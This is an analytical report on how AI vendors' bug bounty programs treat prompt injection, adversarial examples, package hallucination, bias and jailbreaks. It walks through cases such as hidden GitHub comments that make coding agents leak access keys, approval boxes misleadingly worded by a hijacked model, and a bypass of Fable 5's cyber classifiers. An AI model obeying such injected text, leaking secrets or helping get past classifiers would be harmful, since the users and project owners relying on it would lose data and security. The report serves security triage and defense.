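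A strict triager could have raised two objections under Google's 2023 criteria, which were still in force when the paper appeared in August 2025. The instructions were in an event title, so the victim might have seen them, and opening a video call doesn't obviously change her account or assets. Neither objection has much to do with the danger, which is that a stranger could watch her through her camera. Google's October 2025 categories fit the attack better, because an assistant that opens a video call for a stranger has taken a rogue action, and the video is sensitive data.

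The attack also exposes a problem with rating flaws by how much the user has to do. The victim does two things, asking about her calendar and thanking the assistant. If Microsoft received a similar report about its own product, it could call this "some user interaction" and rate the flaw Important. But the paper rates all but one of its attacks "very likely", because they depend only on things people do all the time, such as asking an assistant to read their email. The exception is a phishing attack, which works only if the victim also hands over her details.

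This suggests that triagers would do better to ask whether an attack requires the victim to do anything she would not have done anyway than to count the clicks it needs. Thanking an assistant is a normal part of using it, but clicking a strange link is a mistake that some people will avoid, so it makes sense to rate an attack lower if it needs such a click.

### One technique, three vendors

In 2026 Anthropic, Google and Microsoft each judged the same technique, which the researcher Aonan Guan had used to hijack their coding tools and named "Comment and Control". After finding the first flaw, Guan tested the other products with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. All three tools work on GitHub, a Microsoft-owned site where programmers store code, discuss problems and propose changes. A project's owners can set up an AI agent to run automatically whenever someone proposes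 a change or posts a comment, and on a public project that person can be a stranger.

The agents read the strangers' text on machines that also held the projects' access keys. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that the researchers put instructions in the titles and comments, and the agents found the keys and revealed them through GitHub. Anthropic's tool, for example, could present a stolen key as a finding in its security review. To attack GitHub's Copilot, the researchers put the instructions in a type of comment that isn't displayed on the page. All three vendors confirmed the researchers' findings.

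| Product | Did the victim have to act? | Vendor's verdict | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review | No | Critical | $100 |
| Google's Gemini CLI Action | No | Confirmed | $1,337 |
| GitHub's Copilot Agent | Yes, by assigning the attacker's post to Copilot | Known architectural limitation | $500 |

The rewards don't match the severity ratings or how much each attack depended on the victim's actions. Anthropic rated its flaw 9.4, slightly above EchoLeak, but paid the least. GitHub paid five times as much as Anthropic for an attack that worked only if the victim assigned the task by hand.

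ThreatCluster, a site that collects security news, has a copy of Guan's own account, which includes Anthropic's explanation that the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". On this view, project owners should use the tool only on code from people they trust. That is reasonable for a company's private project but much less convincing for a public one, where a security review is most useful when the code comes from a stranger. Anthropic's position may explain how a critical flaw could earn only $100, because the score measures possible damage while the reward may also reflect what the vendor promised to protect. Neither account includes an explanation of how Anthropic chose the amount.

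GitHub said it already knew about the limitation and told the researchers that their work had "sparked some great internal discussions". Guan agrees that the problem is architectural, but concludes that the vendors should limit what an agent can do after it reads an injected comment. He argues that they gave their agents powerful tools and secret keys in the same place where the agents process untrusted text. He says the injected comment is "not a bug", because reading comments is what the agent is for.

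The vendors' fixes give his argument some support. Google added warnings to its agent's instructions but left the agent's tools unchanged. A model that can mistake a stranger's comment for an instruction can also fail to follow a warning, so the warnings probably make the attack rarer without ending it. Anthropic blocked one command used in the attack and added security advice to its documentation. Guan told SecurityWeek that the attack would still work in principle with different instructions, and that Anthropic should have allowed only the tools that a security review needs. His claim that the attack would still work is a prediction, because he did not try to fully bypass Anthropic's fix.

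Unlike EchoLeak, none of these flaws received a CVE entry, according to The Next Web. Microsoft could fix Copilot on its own servers, which protected customers whether or not they read the advisory. People who run an older version of a coding tool need the warning more, because they have to update it themselves. Google will automatically publish reports submitted from 1 December 2026 that earn at least $10,000, so a report like Guan's, which earned $1,337, would not qualify.

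### When the user has to approve the action

Many agents need the user's approval before they do something risky, such as sending a message or making a purchase. If an injection succeeds only after the user clicks "Allow", the vendor can argue that its protection worked, because the user saw what the agent was about to do and agreed to it.

Whether that argument holds depends on what the user saw. Suppose text in an invoice instructs the assistant to send the customer's address book to a stranger, and a box asks the customer to approve, showing the recipient's address and the name of the file. If ordinary software generated the box from the actual command, the attacker can't change what it shows, and a customer who approves has made an informed choice, though perhaps a careless one. But if the model wrote the description, the attacker's text can influence that too, and the box might say that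 the assistant needs permission to "check the supplier's details". A customer who approves that request has been deceived along with the assistant, so her click doesn't show that she agreed to send her address book.

None of the vendors' injection rules distinguishes between an honest approval box and a misleading one. Under a literal reading of its rules, Microsoft would rate both versions Important, because both need a click and steal another user's data. Google covers leaks that happen "without user approval", so it could reject the honest version but accept the misleading one if it decides that approval based on a false description doesn't count. OpenAI's broader rule on plausible and material harm by its agents could also cover a misleading approval box, even if the hijack doesn't meet the reliability requirement.

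The problem is less obvious in the calendar attack, where the attacker's text told the assistant to wait for the user's next friendly remark before acting. This timing probably made the action look like something the user had just asked for, although she had not agreed to anything. A vendor that treats any message from the user as permission would miss an attack designed to exploit that assumption. Similarly, the programmer who assigned the attacker's post to Copilot had asked it to work on the post, but had not asked it to hand over his keys.

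A researcher can strengthen this kind of report by showing whether an approval box appears and what it says. If the box hides the recipient, misdescribes the action or never appears, the vendor has something specific to fix. If it accurately shows the harmful action, the researcher can still argue that people click "Allow" too readily, which is probably true but harder to report as a bug.

### Connectors and other companies' servers

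The hidden text may reach the assistant through another company's product. If a customer connects her assistant to the invoicing service through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the service's server passes the fraudulent invoice to that assistant, which a different company built.

Each company can blame the other. The invoicing service delivered the invoice exactly as the supplier wrote it and has no control over how an assistant reads it. The assistant's vendor didn't choose the connector and can't repair the server behind it. But only the vendor can stop its agent from sending the address book, so the vendor should normally receive the report. OpenAI accepts this much, since its rules list MCP among the risks its safety program covers.

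Researchers must still obey the third party's terms, since OpenAI has no authority to permit attacks on another company's server. They can often avoid this restriction by connecting a test account to a test server of their own. This shows whether the agent obeys hostile text from a connector, but not whether a particular company's connector lets strangers supply such text.

Sometimes the flaw is in the connector. If the invoicing service's server gives any caller any customer's invoices, the flaw would exist without an AI system, and the report belongs with the invoicing service. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Google counts a flaw as an AI issue only if the interaction with the AI system is an integral part of the problem. An agent that obeys a hidden instruction meets that requirement, but a missing permission check on a server does not.

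Few vendors give researchers guidance on this, judging by the five mentions of supply-chain flaws that Piao and colleagues counted. There are many more possible attack routes. Guan expects his technique to work against any agent that combines untrusted text with tools and secrets, including agents that read email or workplace chat. If he is right, separate rules for each connector would always be out of date. A vendor would do better to state what its agent must never do, whatever the source of the instruction.

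### Is it just social engineering?

Social engineering means tricking a person, for example into revealing a password or paying a false invoice. Bug bounty programs commonly exclude it because the weakness is in someone's judgment and the vendor has no software to fix. Some prompt injections are close to social engineering. Hidden text in an email might make an assistant end its summary by telling the user that her account is at risk and that she must call a certain number. The assistant hasn't leaked anything or used a tool, and the attack succeeds only if she calls.

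A vendor has a reasonable case for refusing the report, because the attacker could have put the same warning in the visible part of the email, and a user who would believe it from the assistant might have believed it there. *Invitation Is All You Need!* partly accepts this reasoning in treating its phishing attack as an exception to the "very likely" rating, since the victim has to provide her details as well as use the assistant normally.

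The researcher can reply that the two messages aren't equally believable. People learn to distrust emails from strangers, but the summary appears in the vendor's own product, in the assistant's usual style. The user can't tell which sentence came from the attacker, and she may have asked for the summary to find out whether the email was safe.

Google's 2025 program accepts phishing through planted web code only if the page carries no "user-generated content" warning, according to SecurityWeek. A user who sees that label knows that Google didn't write the text. An assistant's summary usually has no such label on the sentences an attacker influenced. By the same reasoning, a convincing false warning in a summary ought to qualify, but the phishing rule covers only planted web code.

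The closest match for this attack in Microsoft's rules would be influence on output, which is unrated. OpenAI's rule on hijacked agents might apply if the agent did something harmful, but it is unclear whether repeating a lie to its user counts as an action. A researcher has a better chance of a reward if she can extend the attack, for example by getting the assistant to put private details from the user's mail into a link below the warning. The attack is then a data leak that needs one click, which Microsoft rates Important.

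## When does a model's mistake count as a vulnerability?

AI systems often make mistakes without being attacked. For example, a spam filter lets an advert through, or a chatbot gives the wrong opening hours for a museum. Vendors rarely pay for reports like these. They have more reason to pay when an attacker can reliably make the output wrong and a protective decision or another person's safety depends on that output. This test works fairly well for classifiers, but it is harder to apply to false statements and biased results, because often no attacker caused them.

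### How an attacker fools a classifier

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into categories, such as harmless and malicious files. A misclassification occurs when the model puts an input in the wrong category. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to cause a misclassification.

Suppose a malware detector gives each file a score between 0 and 1 and blocks anything above 0.5. An attacker's file scores 0.93. He adds text that his malware never uses, copied from a well-known harmless program, and the score falls to 0.78. He keeps making small changes, discarding any that raise the score, until the file reaches 0.46. The detector now lets the file through, although the malware does the same damage as before.

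The attacker may not need to make these attempts on the vendor's own system. Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019), in guidance written for Microsoft, describe how someone can query a detector enough times to build a working copy of it, then develop the attack offline against the copy. The vendor might see nothing suspicious until the attacker submits the finished file.

Attackers can also gain from false alarms. Marshall and colleagues give the example of trolls who misuse a word until an automated moderator bans it, which locks out legitimate users whose names match it. An attacker could also overwhelm a security team with fake alerts that look just like real ones.

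### Which wrong verdicts qualify

Under Google's 2023 criteria, a misclassification qualified if an attacker could reliably trigger it in a security control and use it for malicious purposes or gain. A security control is a mechanism that makes a protective decision, such as a spam filter or a permission check. Google excluded wrong outputs with no "compelling attack scenario or feasible path to Google or user harm".

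The exclusion is meant for mistakes like a mislabelled holiday photo. A researcher might find that changing a few pixels always makes a photo album app label a person as a dog, but nobody relies on the app for protection. The same trick would matter much more in a system that compares a customer's face with her passport before opening a bank account.

A malware detector that passes a malicious file fits Google's 2023 rule, but one missed file is weak evidence of a vulnerability. If a detector misses one malicious file in a thousand, a researcher who tries 5,000 will find about five by luck, and the vendor already knows that its detector isn't perfect. Her report is much stronger if adding the same block of text to malicious files gets 60% of them through. Other people could use that technique, and the vendor can test a fix against it. The technique should also be easier to confirm than an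 attack on a chatbot, because a conventional classifier normally gives the same file the same score each time.

The third case is a coding agent that can run commands on a programmer's computer. A second model decides whether each command needs her approval. A stranger's project contains a command that uploads her access keys, but it is written in an unusual way and the second model marks it as harmless. The agent runs it without asking her, and the stranger gets the keys. The vendor could prevent this by requiring approval for any command that sends files elsewhere. If the programmer had typed the disguised command herself, she would only have fooled a check on her own machine.

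Microsoft classes these attacks as "input perturbation", which means altering an otherwise valid input so that a model gives an incorrect output. It rates their severity the same way as prompt injection, so the attack must steal another user's data or perform privileged actions for that user. The permission check fits these criteria well. The malware detector doesn't, because getting a file past it neither steals data nor acts for anyone. A literal reading of Microsoft's table would put it under influence on output, which has no rating.

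Yet Marshall and colleagues list an undetected malicious file as an example of this threat, and note that the result "isn't necessarily an access violation". Microsoft also reserves the right to classify flaws that its table doesn't cover. It would probably take a strong report about its malware detector seriously, but a researcher can't tell from the table what rating to expect.

How Google treats these flaws now is also unclear. SecurityWeek's list of outcomes for the October 2025 program doesn't include misclassification. Particle News, a news summary site, mentions a further category for bypassing access controls, which might cover the flaw in the coding agent's permission check. That flaw would probably qualify anyway because it leaks sensitive data. A way past a spam filter is less certain to qualify because its only immediate result is an unwanted email, and the 2023 wording may no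 longer apply.

Some adversarial examples threaten people's safety without bypassing a security control. Marshall and colleagues describe a self-driving car that runs a stop sign because someone has shone light of a certain colour on it. This clearly passes the test of harm to others, but Microsoft's severity table doesn't cover it because the attacker hasn't taken anyone's data or used anyone's account.

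The report about invisible text encodings, a problem most of the vendors left unfixed at the time, also concerned adversarial examples. A character that takes up no space on the screen changes what the model reads without changing how the sentence looks to a person. The resulting error is a nuisance in a program that translates menus, but it lets an attacker avoid detection in one that screens messages for threats. The researchers had tested general commercial models, whose customers decide what to use them for, so the vendors may not have known whether any customers relied on them for protection. This might partly explain the weak response that Piao and colleagues describe, but it doesn't excuse it, since the vendors could have warned customers who were using the models as filters.

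### Why false answers go to a feedback channel

Vendors are much less willing to accept hallucinations. Google excluded them in 2023, although in its announcement it listed hallucinations and unfair bias among the new concerns that generative AI raises, according to TechRadar's *Google adds generative AI threats to its bug bounty program*.

Kotsovinos and Flynn argue for feedback buttons because safety teams need the recorded context to retrain the model. Their argument is strongest for ordinary factual errors, since correcting a false answer about one museum's opening hours would not fix the model's answers about other museums. The number of possible reports is also a problem. If a chatbot answers 100 million questions a day and gets 1% wrong, it produces a million false answers daily, and finding one takes no security skill.

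Amazon's policy of 25 November 2025 for devices and services such as Alexa, its voice assistant, excludes hallucinations outright. Amazon closes other reports about a model's answers without a reward unless they have a "direct application security impact". It treats reports without that impact as questions of responsible AI use, including those where a model writes malicious code.

The same policy, however, rates "response manipulation providing guidance to customers" as Medium to High. Amazon doesn't explain how this differs from a hallucination, but the difference is probably whether an attacker caused the false answer. On that reading, an assistant that invents a wrong dose for a medicine is hallucinating, while one that gives customers a fraudster's phone number as the helpline, because a stranger planted text, has been manipulated. The invented dose could do more harm, so Amazon's distinction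 doesn't match how dangerous the answer is.

If the researcher's hidden text put a fraudster's bank details in an invoice summary made by an Amazon product, Amazon might rate the flaw High under its rule. She couldn't count on this, because Amazon also excludes phishing and content spoofing. The policy is also inconsistent about solicitation, which it lists both as a possible vulnerability in language models and as out of scope.

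### Invented packages that an attacker can register

Programmers build software partly from packages, ready-made code that they download from public registries. The main ones are PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. A model that writes code sometimes recommends a package that doesn't exist. Normally the installation fails and the programmer looks for something else.

An attacker can exploit this mistake by asking several models many programming questions, noting the package names they invent, and registering malicious packages under those names. Registration is free and requires only an email address. When a model later suggests one of the names to a programmer and she installs the package, the attacker's code runs on her computer. This attack is called slopsquatting, a name that caught on after a post on the social network Mastodon, according to *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion*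 (2025).

*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) was the first large study of package hallucination, in which models invent names of software packages. In the study, 16 models produced 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code and invented 205,474 different package names. About half of the prompts were popular Stack Overflow questions, and a language model wrote the rest from descriptions of popular packages. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) used the same prompts to test five newer models and checked the package names against the live registries. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) compares ways to reduce the error in eight models, some of them very small.

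| Study | Models | Share of package names that were invented |
|---|---|---|
| Spracklen and colleagues | Commercial models from 2023–2024 | 5.2% on average |
| Spracklen and colleagues | Open-source models from 2023–2024 | 21.7% on average |
| Churilov | Five models from October 2025 to March 2026 | 3.6% to 5.0% |
| *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses* | Eight models, Python only | 24.7% on average |
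| *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses* | The same models, with retrieval | 11.5% on average |

Retrieval means that software looks up relevant information and adds it to the prompt before the model answers. The last two rows aren't directly comparable with Churilov's results because the studies used different models and methods, but the leading models of early 2026 were only about as accurate as the best commercial models of 2024. A programmer who runs a small model on her own computer may see a much higher rate of invented package names. Openness alone no longer explains the difference, since DeepSeek V3.2, an open model, invented 4.8% of its package names, a slightly lower rate than OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini.

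These rates are easy to get wrong. Churilov's figures fell by about a fifth when he corrected his method, largely because he had counted some valid code as invented. A Python package can have one name for installation and another in code. For example, programmers install PyYAML but write "import yaml". A researcher who doesn't account for this could report many valid names to a vendor as invented.

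All five models Churilov tested invented the same 104 names. An attacker who registered one of these names might reach customers of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek at once. Finding such names is cheap, as Churilov's queries cost about $1,160 in total.

It is less clear how often attackers register the package names that models invent. People registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names in Churilov's study within about six months. One of those packages contained malware, which npm removed. Churilov didn't inspect the contents of most of the others, and researchers or defenders may have reserved some of the names. The models also recommended at least 23 other names that had hosted malware before the study, even after the registries had removed it.

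Programmers do install packages with invented names. Spracklen and colleagues cite an experiment in which Lanyado, a security researcher, published an empty package under such a name. Other projects began to depend on it, and it drew more than 30,000 downloads in three months. Automated tools probably made some of those downloads, so the total isn't a count of potential victims.

### Would a vendor pay for an invented package name?

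Slopsquatting clearly puts another person's computer at risk. The difficulty is that the attacker doesn't cause the mistake. He predicts it and waits.

A predictable mistake is almost as useful to an attacker as one he can trigger. Suppose a model gives the same invented name in one of every 200 answers about a common task, and 100,000 programmers ask about that task. About 500 of them will see the name. At 0.5%, an attack like this would fall far short of OpenAI's 50% threshold.

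Google's 2023 criteria excluded hallucinations, but they excluded incorrect outputs in general only when there was no feasible path to harm. A hallucinated name that an attacker can register offers such a path, so a triager could have rejected the report under the first rule or accepted it under the second, depending on how strict they were.

The registries can also act, and Churilov went to them first. In April 2026 he sent an earlier, longer list of shared names to PyPI's security team and to Socket, a security company. PyPI told him that 41 of them could still be registered under its naming rules and list of prohibited names. Socket found that outsiders couldn't exploit six of the 18 npm names. Churilov had more trouble reaching npm, because its security mailbox no longer accepted outside reports and its support site directed reports about the registry to a bug bounty program that he considered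 unsuitable for academic research.

Churilov accidentally published the list one day after sending it and didn't notice for almost three months. He later used the accident to test whether publication attracts attackers. In his main comparison, nobody registered any of the 87 published names, while someone registered two of 101 similar unpublished ones. This is only weak evidence that publishing such lists is safe, because the study was too small to detect an increase from about 1% to anything less than about 10%.

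A registry can block the names on a list, but models will keep inventing new ones. The vendor of a coding assistant can deal with more of the problem by checking names before the user sees them. *PackMonitor* (2026) proposes doing this while the model is still writing. However, Spracklen and colleagues point out that checking whether a package exists gives no protection once an attacker has registered the name. A vendor would also have to consider factors such as the package's age and publisher.

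If a researcher sends a model vendor only a list of package names the model invented, the vendor will probably reply that they are hallucinations. She has a stronger case if she can show that the vendor's coding agent installs a newly registered, unknown package without asking the user. Her report then covers what the agent did as well as what the model got wrong, and the vendor has a safeguard to add.

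### Bias bounties

Twitter has paid for reports of model errors that involved no attacker. It used a model to predict which part of a photo people would look at first, and cropped the photo around that point. In October 2020, users complained that the crops didn't treat everyone equally, and Twitter's tests confirmed this. In May 2021, the company began showing ordinary photos uncropped on phones, according to Twitter's *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge*.

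Twitter invited outsiders to look for further harms in its image-cropping model. It called this the industry's first algorithmic bias bounty, but it was a contest rather than a standing program. Twitter accepted entries through HackerOne from 30 July to 6 August 2021, and the prizes totalled $7,000, as Tech Brew (2021) reported. The company released the model and the cropping code and asked entrants to "build their own assessment", according to HotHardware's *Twitter Image Crop Algorithm Shows Racial, Age And Body Type Biases*.

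This left entrants with more to decide than a bug hunter usually has. They had to choose a group of people who might be treated unfairly, find suitable images, measure the difference and explain why it was harmful. The *Twitter Algorithmic Bias Report*, for example, describes a test for class bias using Dollar Street, a collection of photos labelled by household income. The model favoured expensive objects but also cheap rooms. The report argues that this could cause harms including stereotyping and under-representation, but a judge would have to decide how serious they are, because a triager could not settle that by repeating the test.

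The top entry won $3,500. It showed that the model preferred slim, young, light-skinned faces with smooth skin and stereotypically feminine features, according to Platformer's *How Twitter got research right*. The second found that the crops tended to leave out elderly and disabled people. The third used memes in two languages to show that the model favoured Latin script over Arabic. Another prize went to a study of emoji. Twitter presented the results publicly at DEF CON, a hacker conference, whereas many bug bounty programs keep their findings confidential.

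None of these findings would meet the usual conditions for a qualifying vulnerability, because nobody broke into a system and a single bad crop does little damage. The harm comes from a model making the same kind of choice across millions of photos. A contest suits such findings because the judges can compare entries with each other, and the company knows the total cost in advance.

AlgorithmWatch's *Twitter's algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward* praised the experiment but objected that five winners shared only $7,000 and everyone else went unpaid. It also called the cropping algorithm relatively unimportant, and noted that outsiders could already have tested it by posting photos automatically from a dummy account. Twitter had less to lose by opening this algorithm than by opening the ones that choose posts and advertisements, especially as it had already begun to abandon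 automatic cropping.

A report of bias in a model would fit an ordinary bug bounty program more easily if an attacker could exploit the bias. Suppose a bank's fraud detector is less likely to flag payments when the account holder's name is in a certain script. A thief could open an account under such a name, so a researcher who reported the bias would be reporting a way to get past a security control.

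## Why are jailbreaks usually excluded, and when are they paid for?

In a jailbreak, someone deliberately makes the model break its rules. That person is usually the user, so the attack doesn't expose anyone else's data or account, and Piao and colleagues found that vendors mostly refuse to pay for it. The main exception is a contest in which the vendor chooses a dangerous subject, writes a fixed set of forbidden questions and pays whoever gets the model to answer all of them.

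### The case for exclusion

Google gave three reasons for excluding jailbreaks in a review of its AI program's first year, when it paid out more than $50,000. Jailbreaks typically affect only the user's own session, duplicates are hard to identify, and any model may have infinitely many jailbreaks, so complete protection may be infeasible. OpenAI says that fixing such problems often takes substantial research. Both companies also reject reports of a model producing content that people can easily find elsewhere.

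These reasons are convincing for the mildest cases. OpenAI's safety program won't pay, for example, for jailbreaks that make a model use rude language or return information that a search engine would find. If someone gets a chatbot to swear at him, only he sees it, and he learns nothing new. Another user can get the same result with a different prompt, and engineers can't delete swear words from the model.

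In November 2025, OpenAI's security rules also excluded getting a model to explain how to do bad things or to write malicious code. The reasons for these exclusions are weaker, and each needs checking separately.

### Who is harmed?

A jailbreak of a chatbot without tools directly affects only the user's own session, but the output can help the user harm others. If the user gets detailed help with a biological weapon, for example, other people are most at risk. Google wrote that the impact of a jailbreak is hard to assess, but it accepted in the same review that jailbreaks have real negative effects.

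People also share jailbreaks, so one that works could spread from one user to thousands of others. *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* (2026), an intelligence report by the security company ZeroFox, describes continuing discussion of alleged jailbreaks in parts of the internet that search engines don't reach. Some of the discussion concerned two Anthropic models released only a week earlier. ZeroFox didn't present the techniques as proven, so this is evidence of interest more than of harm. In May 2025 Anthropic (2025) began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks for biological threats that people had found on social media or public forums.

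### Could the user have got the answer elsewhere?

A dispute in June 2026 concerned this question. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June with classifiers meant to block help with cyberattacks. Researchers at Amazon found a way past them, and the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one. The US government learned of their report and on 12 June imposed export controls on Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported Fable 5's return on 1 July.

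Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the jailbreak gave the researchers nothing new. The company tested eight other models, including several of its own older ones, and all of them could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, and the comparison directly covers only what the Amazon researchers asked for. The comparison is still the right kind of evidence, because anyone with access to the other models and the report could repeat it.

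People disagreed about whether Fable 5 had been jailbroken. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) stated that the restriction on cyberattacks had failed. OffSeq's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* summarizes a separate claim by a hacker known for jailbreaks. Anthropic replied that his method wasn't a true jailbreak because it hadn't got past the independent classifiers. A bounty program that paid for "jailbreaks" without defining them would face the same dispute over reports like his.

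After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft severity scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, running from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). The score depends on four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available
- how many different targets or tasks it works on
- how little effort it takes to turn it into a working attack
- how easily an attacker could find or obtain the technique

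If a jailbreak adds nothing to what existing tools can do, the scoring stops at CJS-0. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious software vulnerability from December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model discover Log4Shell at that time, when no other tool could, would have been severe, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

Under this approach, a report gets a lower rating if the answer is available elsewhere, but that is no reason to exclude all jailbreaks. Someone has to make the comparison for each report, which is fairly easy when a triager can run the same coding task on eight models. It is much harder for biology, where the triager would need an expert to judge whether a model's answer goes beyond the published literature. Anthropic also opened a HackerOne program where researchers can submit cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 for review, but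 its announcements don't set a reward.

### How many are there, and can anyone fix them?

Paying for jailbreaks becomes a problem when new ones are very easy to find. If a researcher can produce a new version in five minutes by rewording an old one, a vendor that pays $500 for each will spend $25,000 on fifty versions and be hardly any safer. Not knowing how many jailbreaks remain doesn't by itself rule out a bounty, since vendors pay for operating system bugs without knowing how many of those remain.

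The supply of jailbreaks depends on what protects the model. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a test of 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in which 86% succeeded without classifiers and 4.4% with them. Paying for individual jailbreaks would have been impractical without the classifiers. Hundreds of prompts still succeeded with them, but a technique that works on every question might be rare enough to pay for.

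The Fable 5 case is also evidence against the claim that nobody can fix a jailbreak. In under three weeks, Anthropic trained a new classifier that, by its own account, blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases. But the classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Anthropic had already set Fable 5's classifiers to block many probably harmless requests as a safety margin.

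The side effects of fixing jailbreaks are a better argument for excluding them than the one vendors usually give. A permission check that stops strangers from reading invoices doesn't inconvenience legitimate customers, but a wider filter on a model's answers usually blocks some answers they legitimately need. A vendor that patched every reported jailbreak this way could end up with a very safe product that few people want to use, so it makes sense to save such fixes for the jailbreaks that matter most.

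Google said in its review that it would give grants to selected researchers to study jailbreaks, partly to work out how to rate them and recognise duplicates.

### Microsoft's list of harmful content

Microsoft, which doesn't rate the severity of harmful content, sorts it into eleven categories:

- chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, where the answer contains information not readily available to the public
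- false or misleading content meant to deceive the public
- false content about elections
- sexual violence, exploitation or graphic sexual material
- hate speech
- encouragement of self-harm
- incitement to violence
- offensive or abusive language
- unfair treatment of demographic groups
- malicious uses, where the output greatly reduces the effort or skill needed for harmful or illegal activity
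- child sexual exploitation and abuse material, which has its own reporting forms

The list includes both profanity and nerve agents but has no severity ratings, so a researcher can't tell how much more Microsoft cares about one than the other. For every category, Microsoft considers whether the information is available elsewhere, but only the weapons and malicious-use categories mention this. The two categories on false information refer to an intent to deceive, which fits testing poorly because a researcher who makes a chatbot invent an election result in a test isn't trying to deceive anyone.

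Microsoft concentrates on finished services that the public can use, and describes the area as an emerging one in which it welcomes reports.

### What a contest changes

Suppose a vendor writes ten questions whose detailed answers would help someone make a biological weapon, and installs a classifier to block those answers. Fifty researchers each find a different prompt that gets one question answered. In a contest for universal jailbreaks, none of these reports qualifies for the main prize, so the triagers don't have to decide whether to count one flaw or fifty. If one researcher then gets all ten questions answered with a single technique, that researcher wins the prize.

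The vendor does the hardest part of triage when it chooses the questions, because it decides then which answers are dangerous. Reviewers only have to judge whether the model answered in enough detail. Duplicates matter less because the vendor pays the first person to succeed, or pays only for new techniques. The vendor also knows which safeguard failed and can ask the same ten questions again after retraining it. Vetting the entrants keeps the questions and any successful answers within a small group, but it also prevents outsiders from judging whether the questions were well chosen.

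The requirement to answer every question has a weakness, because an attacker with ten separate jailbreaks, one for each question, gets the same information as one with a universal jailbreak, and some attackers may need only a single answer. Anthropic gives a partial defence in its cyber framework, which is that a technique that works broadly is more likely to help with every step of a multi-step attack. The same is probably true of making a weapon. But universality is partly a convenience for the organisers, because it gives them something definite to count.

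Anthropic and OpenAI have both used this design repeatedly.

| Program | Safeguard or model tested | Test | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first trial | Prototype classifiers on Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Ten questions | $15,000 |
| Anthropic, February 2025 | Improved classifiers on Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Eight questions | $20,000 |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Unreleased classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Universal jailbreak on weapons topics | $25,000 |
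| Anthropic, as of March 2026 | Classifiers on its most advanced model | Set of biological questions | $35,000 |
| OpenAI, September 2025 | GPT-5 | Ten questions | $25,000 |
| OpenAI, April 2026 | GPT-5.5 in Codex Desktop | Five questions | $25,000 |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | GPT-5.6 and later models | Set biosafety challenge | $50,000 |

### Anthropic's trials

In the first trial, Anthropic gave invited researchers early access to an unreleased safeguard. They could use any jailbreaking technique, but had to get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions with one jailbreak. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying. None succeeded, so nobody earned the $15,000 reward for a universal jailbreak.

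The prototype refused too many harmless questions, which made it harder to jailbreak but less useful as a product. It also used a lot of computing power. Anthropic built an improved version and tested it on a sample of 5,000 real conversations. The refusal rate was only 0.38 percentage points higher than without classifiers, a difference that was not statistically significant, and the system cost 23.7% more to run.

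Anthropic opened this version to the public from 3 to 10 February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. On the third day, it announced prizes of $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. The 339 participants had more than 300,000 exchanges with the model and spent roughly 3,700 hours on the challenge.

Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but then four entrants did. One had a universal jailbreak. Anthropic judged another's to be borderline universal, partly because it needed substantial changes for some of the questions. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* says the other two used several separate jailbreaks. Anthropic had promised $30,000 in prizes, but it added more for the two entrants who had won neither of the original prizes, and paid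 the four entrants $55,000 in total.

The results depended on an automated grader. Anthropic had Claude compare each answer with one from an internal model that had no safeguards, and decide whether the two shared enough detail. The grader refused to grade about 1% of all submissions, and 10% of those for the fourth question, because of the dangerous material in them. Anthropic estimated that 0.26% of submissions would have had a different result if it had run the grader again. Anthropic regraded the attempts of the two people who had stopped one level short, so the errors probably didn't change who won.

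The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned at once from the grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas someone trying to make a weapon would have to test the instructions in practice. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. In normal operation, it could have investigated users who kept triggering them and updated the classifiers against a new technique.

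The program of May 2025 was again by invitation and ran until 18 May. Four days later, Anthropic moved its participants to a new program for Claude Opus 4. By March 2026, Anthropic had a program with no end date, in which accepted researchers can report jailbreaks. They get free access to a copy of its most advanced model with the same classifiers that customers face. The reward of up to $35,000 depends on how detailed and accurate the answers obtained by the jailbreak are, so a technique that gets vague answers to every question may earn much less than the maximum.

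One of the program's stated aims is to check whether Anthropic's monitoring detects the attacks. Failed attempts can therefore still provide useful information, though Anthropic pays only for successful jailbreaks.

### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI took up the same idea in July 2025, when its *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) invited researchers to defeat a ten-level biological and chemical challenge on ChatGPT agent. Testing for a similar GPT-5 contest began on 16 September.

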